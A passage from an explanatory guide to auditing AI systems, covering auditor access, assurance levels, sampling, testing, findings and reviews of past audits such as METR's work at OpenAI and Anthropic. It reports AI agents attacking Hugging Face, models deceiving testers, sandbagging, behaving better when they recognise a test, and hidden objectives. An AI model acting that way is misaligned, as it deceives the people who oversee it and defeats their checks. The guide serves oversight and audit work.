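| Documents and staff | Reads policies, decisions and incident records; interviews people | Who decided what, and why | How the model behaves today |

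Specialists call query access "black-box", full access to a model's internals "white-box", and anything in between "grey-box". Under the EU's Code of Practice, evaluators are to receive "sufficient access", free of charge according to Fortune (2026). This can include model internals and versions without safeguards. But Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, note that "sufficient" remains ambiguous.

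The invented company can show an auditor its instructions, documents and conversation logs, but it can only query the supplier's model. The auditor might see that the assistant retrieved the current refund terms and then quoted the old ones, without being able to find out why.

### Whether queries are enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that queries alone can't support a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions bias which ones they choose. They may also misidentify the cause of a failure if they don't know how the developer designed the system. For example, if the assistant gives bad advice to customers who write in capital letters, a tester might blame the capitals when the real cause is an instruction that sends angry customers to an outdated document.

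Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that query access should be the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself, works on any kind of model and exposes fewer secrets. They also argued that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the developer passes on the system's real answers and the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

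In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, put numbers on the disagreement. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of the audited model each network could see, how many queries it got and how large it was. The value of access depended on the task:

- **Fairness.** The networks estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. For reasonably large networks, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.
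- **Swapped answers.** A dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. Networks that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries they had. Access to internals improved detection.
- **Lies.** The networks tried to spot lies told by four language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internals, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one internal layer. Further layers added almost nothing.

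The result on lies suggests a compromise: a developer could show the auditor one layer's values without handing over the weights. However, with the most data and access, the networks' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. The first two tasks also used small classifiers, not language models.

Casper and colleagues therefore seem right that auditors need more than queries to detect deception, whether by a developer or a model. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, but a team limited to queries did not. Queries can be enough to check claims about a system's outputs. For example, a customer who suspects that the invented company's assistant gives worse refund advice in Spanish should ask for more test questions before asking for access to the model's weights.

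### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access with time and scope in their AI Assurance Levels. In January 2026, they estimated when each level might become feasible.

| Level | Access | Duration | Scope | Confidence | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, with reasoning traces and with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Weeks to a few months | One system and the decisions about it | Finds glaring failures, but relies heavily on the company's statements | Already |
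| AAL-2, moderate | Some internals; versions without safeguards; samples of training logs; computing records; past incidents; staff from several teams | Months at least | One or more systems, and company practices | Finds carelessness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a sustained cover-up | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | All models' internals; training data; internal messages about safety; any relevant employee | Several years | The whole company | Finds most concealment, including major secret training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
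| AAL-4, very high | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous | The whole company, including its hardware | Finds deliberate deception, even fairly small secret training runs | Possibly late 2027 |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These might be, for example, companies that had a system within three months of the state of the art at some point in the past year. The paper doesn't specify who should reach the two highest levels, which might cost several million dollars a year, but it encourages leading developers to try them. AAL-4 could eventually be used to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

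Brundage and colleagues use levels mainly so that readers know what an auditor took on trust. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but readers still wouldn't know whether the company had followed its own rules. An AAL-2 auditor could report having repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Higher levels cost more and expose more secrets, so Brundage and colleagues would reserve them for cases where a wrong conclusion would do serious harm or the company has strong reasons to cut corners.

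The labels could mislead because accountants also use "limited assurance" for a recognised type of conclusion, whereas Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields wouldn't count an AAL-1 engagement as an audit.

A more basic objection is that each level bundles access, time and scope, although different claims need them in different proportions. Judging by Goyal and colleagues' results, an AAL-1 auditor with thousands of queries could answer a fairness question better than an AAL-2 auditor with a few dozen. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The levels are still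 useful for describing an audit, but an auditor still needs to ask what each claim requires.

Developers have recently begun to offer more access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models in training and speak directly to staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that a METR team had started on similar terms. The six team members use company equipment and internal tools, but Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

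OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Even employee-level access alone wouldn't meet AAL-3, which requires authority to examine any system, process or decision.

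### Making deep access safe

Hurel and colleagues, who drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, conclude that every kind of access carries some risk. Permission to change a model is the most dangerous, because an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or plant a hidden fault. Permission to query it is among the safest, but a rival could still send enough queries to train an imitation. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally pass know-how from one developer to another. Supervising visitors also takes up the developer's staff time.

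Six procedures reduce these risks, but each makes the auditor's work harder.

| Procedure | What it involves | Cost to the auditor | How to reduce the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted staff | Background checks and confidentiality agreements; each person sees only what the task needs | Fewer specialists, and the company may reject the toughest | Agree on the grounds for rejection beforehand |
| On-site reading room | The auditor reads sensitive papers there and takes no copies | Slow work, and little evidence to show a reviewer later | The company stores the papers and the auditor's notes, and the auditor keeps their hashes |
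| Secured machines | Company laptops that block exports, with passwords that expire when the audit ends | The auditor's own software may not run | Test the software a week before the audit |
| Logged queries | The company records use, to catch copying or theft | The company learns the test questions and could prepare for them | Staff outside the model team hold the log until the report is final |
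| Graded redaction | The board gets the full report, and the public a shorter one | Outsiders can't check all the reasoning | The auditor states whether the cuts affect the conclusion |
| Named contact | One person receives every request and has a deadline for answering | That person can filter or delay evidence | The auditor keeps a request log and may approach staff directly |

Illinois will let developers impose security protocols of this kind on auditors, so the engagement letter should settle the details.

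A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, could run the auditor's tests without revealing the questions to the company or the model to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in production.

Two stricter measures were under discussion in October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). One would have a developer's employees observe the visiting evaluators, which could discourage other staff from speaking frankly. The other would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would limit leaks but also tie up scarce specialists and make it harder to compare developers.

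#### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms on which three outside researchers examined the attack. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions, which didn't cover the effectiveness of safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had also shut off from its own researchers. The Decoder reports that METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

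OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search that produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. To check the larger collection, the researchers took 100 random messages from the agents' shared message board and looked for the transcripts that produced them. They concluded that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any auditor who has to rely on data the company selected can check it the same way.

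The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the researchers used AI agents to analyse them. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free computing for this and raised the rate limit tenfold. An auditor with the same transcripts but an ordinary account would have learned much less in six days.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. It also stated at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. These disclosures are a good model for redacted reports. METR acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had affected its judgement in drafting and redaction, though it stood by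 its conclusions.

### Interviewing staff

Managers can easily steer interviews. They may choose the most enthusiastic employees, sit in on the conversation or send round suggested answers, often just because they want the visit to go smoothly. The auditor can prevent most of this:

1. Choose the interviewees from the staff list and the change log. Include someone who objected to a release, someone on the night shift and, if possible, someone who has left.
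2. Have the company tell staff in writing that they may speak freely, that their confidentiality agreements don't prevent it, and where to report retaliation.
3. See each person alone. If the company insists that a lawyer attend, record that in the report.
4. Ask about particular events. "Show me the last change you refused" is harder to rehearse than "Do you follow the release policy?"
5. Put the same question separately to the manager and the person who does the work, then compare the answers with the records.
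6. Ask whether anyone discussed the interview with them beforehand.
7. Let the interviewee, not the manager, correct the notes.

An auditor can't always keep a source anonymous. The invented company has only one reviewer, so everyone will know who said that the release manager pushes changes through on Fridays. The auditor should treat the remark as a lead and check the change log for Friday afternoon approvals that took only a few seconds. The report can then base the finding on the log without quoting the reviewer.

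Interviews can also help an auditor understand the records. METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had compiled the data it supplied.

### When lawyers withhold evidence

Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from courts and opponents if the communications were made to get legal advice. Many countries also protect documents prepared for a lawsuit. Showing such material to an outside auditor can end the protection, so lawyers may refuse access even when the company has nothing to hide. The rules vary by country and type of document, so the company should take legal advice before the audit starts.

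Legal privilege causes the most trouble when lawyers run an incident investigation. Suppose a company's AI assistant gives 300 customers the wrong refund deadline, and the company's law firm asks the engineers to send their accounts of what happened only to the firm. When the auditor asks six months later what caused the error, the only full explanation is in a privileged memo.

The company can avoid this by keeping two files. The ordinary incident record contains the times, versions, cause, repair and retest, and the auditor can see all of it. The lawyers' file contains their advice on liability. Staff shouldn't copy a lawyer into routine emails to try to make them privileged, because that usually doesn't work and makes the company look evasive.

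When a company claims privilege over documents, the auditor should ask for a list of them, with dates, authors and general subjects. The auditor can then look for the same facts in the logs and ask the engineers what they saw. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A valid claim of privilege is a justification, so the auditor shouldn't draw such an inference from it. But if the cause of the error remains unknown, the auditor can't conclude that the company fixed it, and should report the gap as a scope limitation.

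### The least access for five claims

| Claim | Least access needed to verify it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "Our assistant gets at most 2% of refund questions wrong" | Queries to the version customers use, and the refund terms in force that day | How later versions will do |
| "A reviewer approves every change before release" | Complete change and approval records, the release software's settings and interviews; no access to the model | Whether the approvals were wise |
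| "Even without safeguards, our model can't help a novice make a biological weapon" | Queries to a version without safeguards, with reasoning traces, and fine-tuning by specialists | Whether someone more skilled could draw out the ability |
| "Our model doesn't deceive its testers" | Reasoning traces, logs of real use and some internals | A great deal, because lie detectors do badly on unfamiliar lies |
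| "We have trained no large model in secret" | Complete computing records, checked against the hardware and the bills, and interviews | Whether the company has hardware that the auditor doesn't know about |

Auditors could verify the first two claims today. Verifying the third would require specialists and tight security. Most current audits cannot verify the last two, so a company that makes either claim should say how much of it an outsider has been able to check.

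Sometimes the auditor needs more of the same access rather than deeper access. A pass on the 500-question refund test can leave the assistant's true error rate in doubt, but a longer test may resolve this. If the assistant gets 10 out of 1,000 questions wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which supports the claim without anyone examining the model's internals.

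## Testing the controls and reporting the result

Once auditors have access, they can test whether staff followed the controls and how the AI system behaves. A few dozen records can show that staff usually followed a rule, but an AI system that answers hundreds of test prompts without fault may still fail thousands of times a year. The auditors then turn the results into findings and a conclusion that readers can use.

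### A walkthrough of one change

The auditor begins with a walkthrough. Suppose they pick change 612, in which the invented company extended its refund deadline from 14 days to 30. They follow it through the company's own software and ask each person to show what they did:

1. The head of customer service requested the change. The auditor checks the request against the new refund terms.
2. An engineer edited the document from which the assistant takes its refund advice. The auditor compares the old text with the new.
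3. The release manager ran the 500-question refund test, and the assistant got six answers wrong. The auditor reads all six and finds that four were right, because the answer key still gave the deadline as 14 days.
4. The reviewer signed off the change. The auditor asks to see the reviewer's screen, which shows the score but not the wrong answers.
5. The engineer released the change. The auditor checks that the live version is the one the reviewer approved.

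The auditor has found two faults in the design of the controls, although nobody broke a rule. Nobody updates the answer key when the refund terms change, so an assistant that still quoted the old deadline would have scored better. The reviewer also can't tell whether the wrong answers were trivial or serious.

The PCAOB recommends asking questions that go beyond the single case, so the auditor asks the reviewer what happens to changes when the reviewer is on leave. The reviewer says, "They wait until I'm back." The auditor notes this as a claim to check.

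### Methods in order of strength

The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance. An auditor of an AI system can also test the system directly. These tests give the strongest evidence about the assistant's answers but hardly any about whether staff followed the rules.

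| Method | At the invented company | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the reviewer how they check a change | People may describe the rule instead of what they do |
| Observation | Watch the reviewer check three changes | It covers one afternoon, and people take more care when someone is watching |
| Inspection | Read the records of past sign-offs | A signature doesn't show that the reviewer looked at anything |
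| Re-performance | Repeat a past review from the same test results | It is slow and needs someone who could do the reviewer's job |
| Direct test | Put new refund questions to the assistant | Good answers may be due to luck |

Auditors of financial controls must do more than ask the responsible staff whether a control is in place. A Canadian standard for other subjects, reproduced by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, has the same requirement.

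Inspection can also mislead an auditor. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body for auditors of public companies, warns that checking for a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review worked. An auditor needs evidence of what the reviewer examined, what looked wrong and how the reviewer resolved it. At the invented company, the auditor could take ten approved changes, look at the test results the reviewer had, and decide independently whether to approve each change. If the auditor would have refused two of them, the ten signatures are much weaker evidence of effective review than they first appeared.

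The PCAOB notes that an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control has failed than to conclude that it works. If five of the first ten changes have no sign-off, the auditor doesn't need to examine another 50 to know that the control isn't working.

### Sampling the 1,200 changes

Software can check the timing of all 1,200 sign-offs, and the PCAOB suggests examining every item when an auditor can automate the test. But someone has to read the records to judge whether the right person approved the right version after seeing the right test. Reading all 1,200 at half an hour each would take 600 hours, so the auditor reads a random sample of 59.

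Suppose all 59 sampled changes have a valid sign-off. If 5% of the year's changes (60 of them) lacked one, each random draw would have a 95% chance of picking a change with a valid sign-off. The chance of that happening 59 times in a row is 0.95^59, or about 0.048, and it would be even smaller if the deviation rate were above 5%. Auditors would therefore say they are about 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

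The total number of changes hardly matters. A sample of 59 would support the same conclusion about 120,000 changes, as long as the auditor drew it at random from all of them. The number of deviations in the sample matters much more. The table's last column comes from AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide for accountants.

| Deviations found | Upper limit on the deviation rate, from 59 changes | Sample needed to support a 5% limit |
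|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 59 |
| 1 | 7.8% | 93 |
| 2 | 10.3% | 124 |

A sample of 59 reveals common failures more reliably than rare ones. If the true deviation rate is 2%, or 24 changes, the sample will miss all of them about 30% of the time. To support a limit of 2%, the auditor would need to test 149 changes and find no deviations.

The 5% limit is a convention from financial auditing. PCAOB's *AS 2315* suggests a limit of 5% or less when the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when other tests also support the conclusion. It points out that a payment without a recorded approval may still be correct. An unreviewed change to an AI assistant may also be harmless, but 60 unreviewed changes would be far too many if any of them could let the assistant pay refunds. The auditor could examine every change to the assistant's tools and sample the rest. A high deviation rate among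 the tool changes wouldn't show that the other changes had a similar rate, because the auditor didn't choose the tool changes at random.

The calculation also depends on how the auditor draws and counts the sample:

- **Source.** The auditor should draw from a list of changes that went live, not from a list of approvals. A list of approvals can't contain a change that nobody approved.
- **Period.** Every change in the period needs a chance of selection. If the auditor draws the sample in October, they need further evidence for November and December.
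- **Missing records.** The PCAOB ordinarily has auditors count an item as a deviation if they can't test it. Two missing files would therefore raise the upper limit to 10.3%, even if the other 57 changes were in order.
- **Size.** The auditor should fix the sample size before looking at the results. Suppose the auditor finds one deviation in 59, adds 34 more changes to reach 93, and finds nothing else. An auditor who works this way would pass a control with a 5% deviation rate about 7.5% of the time, instead of 5%. The AICPA guide describes sampling in two to four stages for auditors who want this flexibility, but they have to plan the stages in advance.

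In this example, the auditor finds one deviation among the 59 changes. On 5 August the release manager approved a change to the refund instructions, although the policy reserves approval for the reviewer. The PCAOB directs auditors to consider the nature and cause of deviations as well as their rate, so the auditor asks why this one happened. The reviewer was on leave that week and had said the change would wait, but it didn't. The auditor searches the log for every approval by the release manager and finds 26, all from the same week.

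The 26 approvals were 2.2% of the year's changes, so a random sample of 59 had about a 27% chance of missing them all. The auditor found the problem in the sample but needed the full search to measure its extent.

### Testing the assistant itself

The same arithmetic is less reassuring for an AI system. Suppose the auditor runs 900 test conversations and the assistant never reveals one customer's address to another. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.33%. If the assistant handles a million conversations a year, the result is compatible with up to about 3,300 leaks a year.

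The auditor would need about three million test conversations without a leak to support a limit of one leak in a million. For rare and serious failures like this one, testing a control is often more practical. If the assistant's account is restricted to the logged-in customer's record, the auditor can check that restriction and try to get round it, which gives better evidence than another thousand ordinary conversations.

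Even the 0.33% upper limit assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor wrote 30 questions and reworded each one 30 times, the assistant may handle all the versions of a question in the same way. In the worst case, the 900 tests provide no more information than 30 independent tests, and the upper limit rises to about 9.5%.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real conversations involve an account shared by a family, and the assistant always reveals an address in them. If none of the tests involves a shared account, the assistant could pass all 900 and still leak 10,000 addresses per million conversations, three times the supposed limit. The auditor can reduce this risk by drawing test questions from recent conversations, with personal details removed, instead of inventing them all.

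#### Adversarial inputs

Someone who wants the assistant to fail will keep trying questions until one works, then reuse or publish it. A wording that ordinary customers would use once in ten million conversations could become common within a day. The 0.33% limit therefore doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, because attackers don't choose their questions at random.

Brundage and colleagues recommend testing safeguards against strong attacks, not just weak attempts or ordinary questions. They also favour giving testers some room to improvise, because a fixed list of attacks can miss new kinds of failure. The test report should describe the testers' skills, tools and time, and list every attack that succeeded. "Two specialists tried for five days to obtain another customer's address and failed" is more informative than "the assistant resisted 99.8% of attacks", because the testers could raise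 that percentage by adding hundreds of weak attacks.

#### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Brundage and colleagues warn about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly to avoid triggering a safety threshold. A model might also behave better during a test than it does with real users. And if a developer has trained a model on the test questions, a good score may show only that the model has learned the answers.

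The auditor can make a test harder to recognise by copying the way customers write and spreading the questions over several days and accounts. Five hundred perfectly spelled refund questions from one new account don't resemble normal customer messages. The auditor could also compare the test results with graded samples of real conversations. If the assistant gets 1.6% of refund questions wrong in the test but 6% wrong with customers, something is wrong with the test.

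Brundage and colleagues also recommend that companies promise not to view, keep or train on the auditor's questions without permission. The auditor can add a distinctive marker, called a "canary", to the test data, which may later reveal whether someone trained a model on the test. These precautions don't prove that a model behaved as it normally would, so the report should describe which ones the auditor took.

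When a test runs over several days, the assistant changes in the meantime, so the auditor should either test a frozen copy or record which version gave each answer. Before reporting, they should also check how the tested version differs from the live one.

### From a deviation to a finding

The finding "Some approvals did not follow procedure" is useless to the company and its customers, even if it is true. Under *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's auditing rules, auditors develop four elements of a finding as far as they are relevant: criteria (the requirement), condition (what actually happened), cause, and effect (the consequence). Adding a remedy gives the company something to act on.

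The auditor's finding on the 26 approvals might read:

| Part | Text of the finding |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The release policy requires the named reviewer to sign off each change before release. |
| Fact | The release manager approved 26 of the year's 1,200 changes. All 26 date from 3 to 9 August, when the reviewer was on leave. The release manager had also run the tests on these changes. |
| Cause | The policy names no deputy, and the release software accepts an approval from anyone who has permission to release changes. |
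| Consequence | Nobody independent checked the 26 changes. One of them led the assistant to give 140 customers the wrong refund deadline. The same could happen whenever the reviewer is away. |
| Remedy | The company should appoint a trained deputy who doesn't run the tests, and restrict approvals to the reviewer and the deputy. It should review the other 25 changes and contact the 140 customers. |

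The cause is the hardest part of an audit finding to get right. Recording it as "human error" would probably lead only to a reminder, so the auditor should keep asking why until they reach something the company can change.

Sometimes nobody knows the cause of an error. If the assistant gets 14 of 500 refund questions wrong, the company may trace nine of the errors to an outdated document but have no explanation for the other five. The auditor should state in the finding that the cause of those five is unknown. The remedy might then be to send similar questions to a person until the company understands the errors.

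Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training text for auditors, counts potential consequences as effects, as well as actual ones. The auditor should make clear which consequences have happened and which might, as the finding above does.

The auditor can recommend that only the reviewer and the deputy be able to approve changes. But if the auditor also designs the new approval system, rules such as California's AB 1405 will require someone else to audit it next year.

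### Material and minor findings

A finding is material if it could reasonably change a decision made by someone who relies on the report, and minor otherwise. If a reviewer approved the right version but mistyped its number in a comment, the company should correct the comment, but the error would not lead a customer to cancel a contract.

The 26 approvals are well under the 5% limit, but the finding is probably material to a customer who wants to know whether someone independent reviews every change. In its rules on financial controls, the PCAOB judges a weakness by how likely the controls are to miss an error and how large that error could be, whether or not an error has occurred. By that test, the finding would be serious even if all 26 changes had been harmless.

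Minor findings can also add up to a material one. The outdated answer key might seem minor if a careful reviewer read the answers, but this company's reviewer sees only the score, and for one week there was no independent reviewer. Together, these faults could let a wrong refund deadline reach customers unnoticed.

Another control may make a finding less serious, but only if it would catch the same error. Suppose staff grade 50 random conversations a week, and the wrong deadline comes up in 2% of conversations. Each weekly sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. That gives some protection, but staff could easily miss the error or find it only after hundreds of customers had received bad advice.

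Auditors plan their work to find material problems and will miss some minor ones. The PCAOB therefore tells auditors not to issue a report stating that they noted no minor deficiencies. Likewise, a clean report on the invented company would not mean that it had no minor problems.

### The overall conclusion

The auditor then has to reach a conclusion on the whole subject of the audit. IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised)*, a standard for financial audits, describes three alternatives to a clean opinion: a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion and a disclaimer of opinion. The same terms work for other subjects. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes an example of each for companies' sustainability reports.

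| Conclusion | When the auditor gives it | Example from the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The company met the criteria in all material respects | One sign-off for a spelling correction came ten minutes late |
| Qualified | There is a material problem or gap in the evidence, but it isn't pervasive | The company met its release policy except in the week of 3 to 9 August |
| Adverse | The problem is both material and pervasive | Half of the year's changes had no valid sign-off |
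| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks evidence, and the possible effect is both material and pervasive | The company lost eight months of its change log |

A problem is pervasive if it affects many parts of the subject or a large share of it. CPA Ireland, an accountancy body, gives 50% of an account balance as an example of a large share, but leaves the decision to the auditor. In an AI audit, a fault in a single control could be pervasive if every release depends on that control.

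The rules differ on when an auditor should give a qualified or an adverse conclusion. Under the PCAOB's rules for auditing a company's financial controls, one material weakness requires an adverse opinion. The 26 approvals could therefore lead to a qualified conclusion under one set of rules and an adverse one under another. A customer comparing two suppliers should read the findings before deciding that the one with the adverse report is worse.

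Auditors must also decide how a scope limitation affects the conclusion. Suppose the company refuses to provide the test records for March. If the rest of the year is in order and March was an ordinary month, the auditor might qualify the conclusion. If most of the risky changes were made in March, the auditor may have to disclaim a conclusion. The PCAOB's rules for auditing financial controls are stricter. If a company restricts the auditor's work, the auditor must disclaim an opinion or withdraw.

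Before issuing the report, auditors working under the PCAOB's rules also get written statements from managers, including one that they have disclosed every control deficiency they know of. A refusal to provide these statements counts as a scope limitation. An AI auditor could ask the chief executive to confirm in writing that the company has disclosed every serious incident and every route by which a change can reach customers. The statement is weak evidence, but it makes it harder for the company to claim later that it forgot to mention a route such as the settings page.

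### Response, repair and retesting

The company should respond to each finding separately. It can accept the finding and name a person and a date for the repair, or dispute it and supply evidence. For example, the invented company might argue that the reviewer approved three of the 26 changes by phone while on leave. If messages from that week confirm this, the auditor should correct the number of changes that had no independent check. If the only evidence is the reviewer's recollection, the finding should stand. Brundage and colleagues recommend documenting the company's objections and, where appropriate, including them in the final record, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

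The board should hear about serious problems before the report comes out. In audits of financial controls, the PCAOB requires the auditor to report material weaknesses in writing to management and the board's audit committee before issuing the report. This gives directors time to ask questions before management settles on an explanation for customers.

A retest has to recreate the conditions in which the control failed. The invented company could appoint a deputy in September and show the auditor 59 perfect sign-offs from October, but these would not test the repair if the reviewer was at work all month. The auditor should first try to approve a change from the release manager's account on a test copy of the release software. They should then examine every change from the reviewer's next week of leave. If no leave is due soon, the company can have the deputy take over for a week.

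The auditor should retest the assistant with new questions on the same subjects, because engineers who know which 14 refund questions it got wrong can correct those answers without fixing the underlying problem. The auditor should also ask a broader set of questions to check that the repair hasn't caused new errors elsewhere.

A successful retest does not change the conclusion for the period already audited, but the auditor can issue a short follow-up report that gives the date of the repair and describes the retest and its result.

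### Events that should reopen an audit

An AIUC-1 certificate comes with a schedule of quarterly tests, but many audit reports have no such schedule. Brundage and colleagues suggest timing reviews according to how quickly each part of the audit's subject changes. An auditor might examine governance once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the system's behaviour continuously.

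They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. Reopening the audit for each of the invented company's 1,200 changes would be absurd, and never reopening it would leave customers relying on an outdated report. The company and the auditor can agree on a list of events in the engagement letter:

| Event | What to examine again |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the underlying model | The assistant's answers and its resistance to attack |
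| The assistant gains a new power, such as paying refunds | The risk assessment, permissions and limits, and new attacks aimed at that power |
| The company replaces its release software | The design of the release gate and a sample of changes made since |
| The reviewer leaves | The successor's competence and authority, and how well they check changes |
| A serious incident occurs | The controls that should have prevented it, and whether the audit missed a warning |
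| Someone finds that the company gave the auditor false or incomplete records | Every conclusion that relied on those records |

The company shouldn't be the only one to decide whether an event is on the list, because it has a reason to keep a favourable report in force. The letter could require the company to tell the auditor about any possible trigger within five working days and let the auditor decide what to reopen.

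Often only part of the report needs to lapse. If the supplier replaces the model on 3 May, the conclusion about refund advice no longer applies, but the conclusion about last year's sign-offs still stands. The company should tell its customers this in a dated notice beside the report on its website, without waiting for the next audit.

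## What audits so far have found and missed

Outside examinations of AI have ranged from three researchers reading one company's risk report to the audits a city law requires of employers who use certain hiring software. Many are not full audits, because the criteria are vague or the company controls what the auditor may publish. They are still the best evidence of what auditors find and miss.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

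Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses the catastrophic risks from the company's models. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic makes eight main claims in that section, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that it could probably mitigate catastrophic harm from the misalignment it does know about.

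*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They didn't have the employee-level access that Anthropic announced for a METR team in October, so they had to take much of the underlying evidence on trust.

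Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

METR agreed with Anthropic, but that agreement could soon be out of date. If limited capabilities are the main protection, a more capable model could remove that protection even if every safeguard works as well as before.

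The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders couldn't have reached that view from the published report, and they still can't judge how much weaker the monitoring is because they haven't seen the examples.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments, mostly to wording, and kept all its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but the veto would matter more for a harsher one. If a company blocked publication, outsiders might never learn that the review existed.

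METR had made similar criticisms earlier in the year. In a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

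The sabotage review also offers limited evidence of how a company responds to an audit, because Anthropic revised its report during the review. METR (2026) reviewed a version dated 11 February and then a revised one received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match. A better-argued report is useful, but it isn't evidence that the models or safeguards improved.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

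For its next, much deeper assessment, METR had staff work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how fast the company was improving its models and how much of any speed-up came from AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and staff's use of AI.

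METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main calculation used an index that Anthropic compiles from benchmark scores, and other ways of doing the calculation gave quite different answers:

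| Calculation | Growth in scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range from alternative choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

At 1.1 times its former pace, Anthropic would hardly have sped up, while at 2.9 times it would be making almost three years of its former progress every year. METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when other developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

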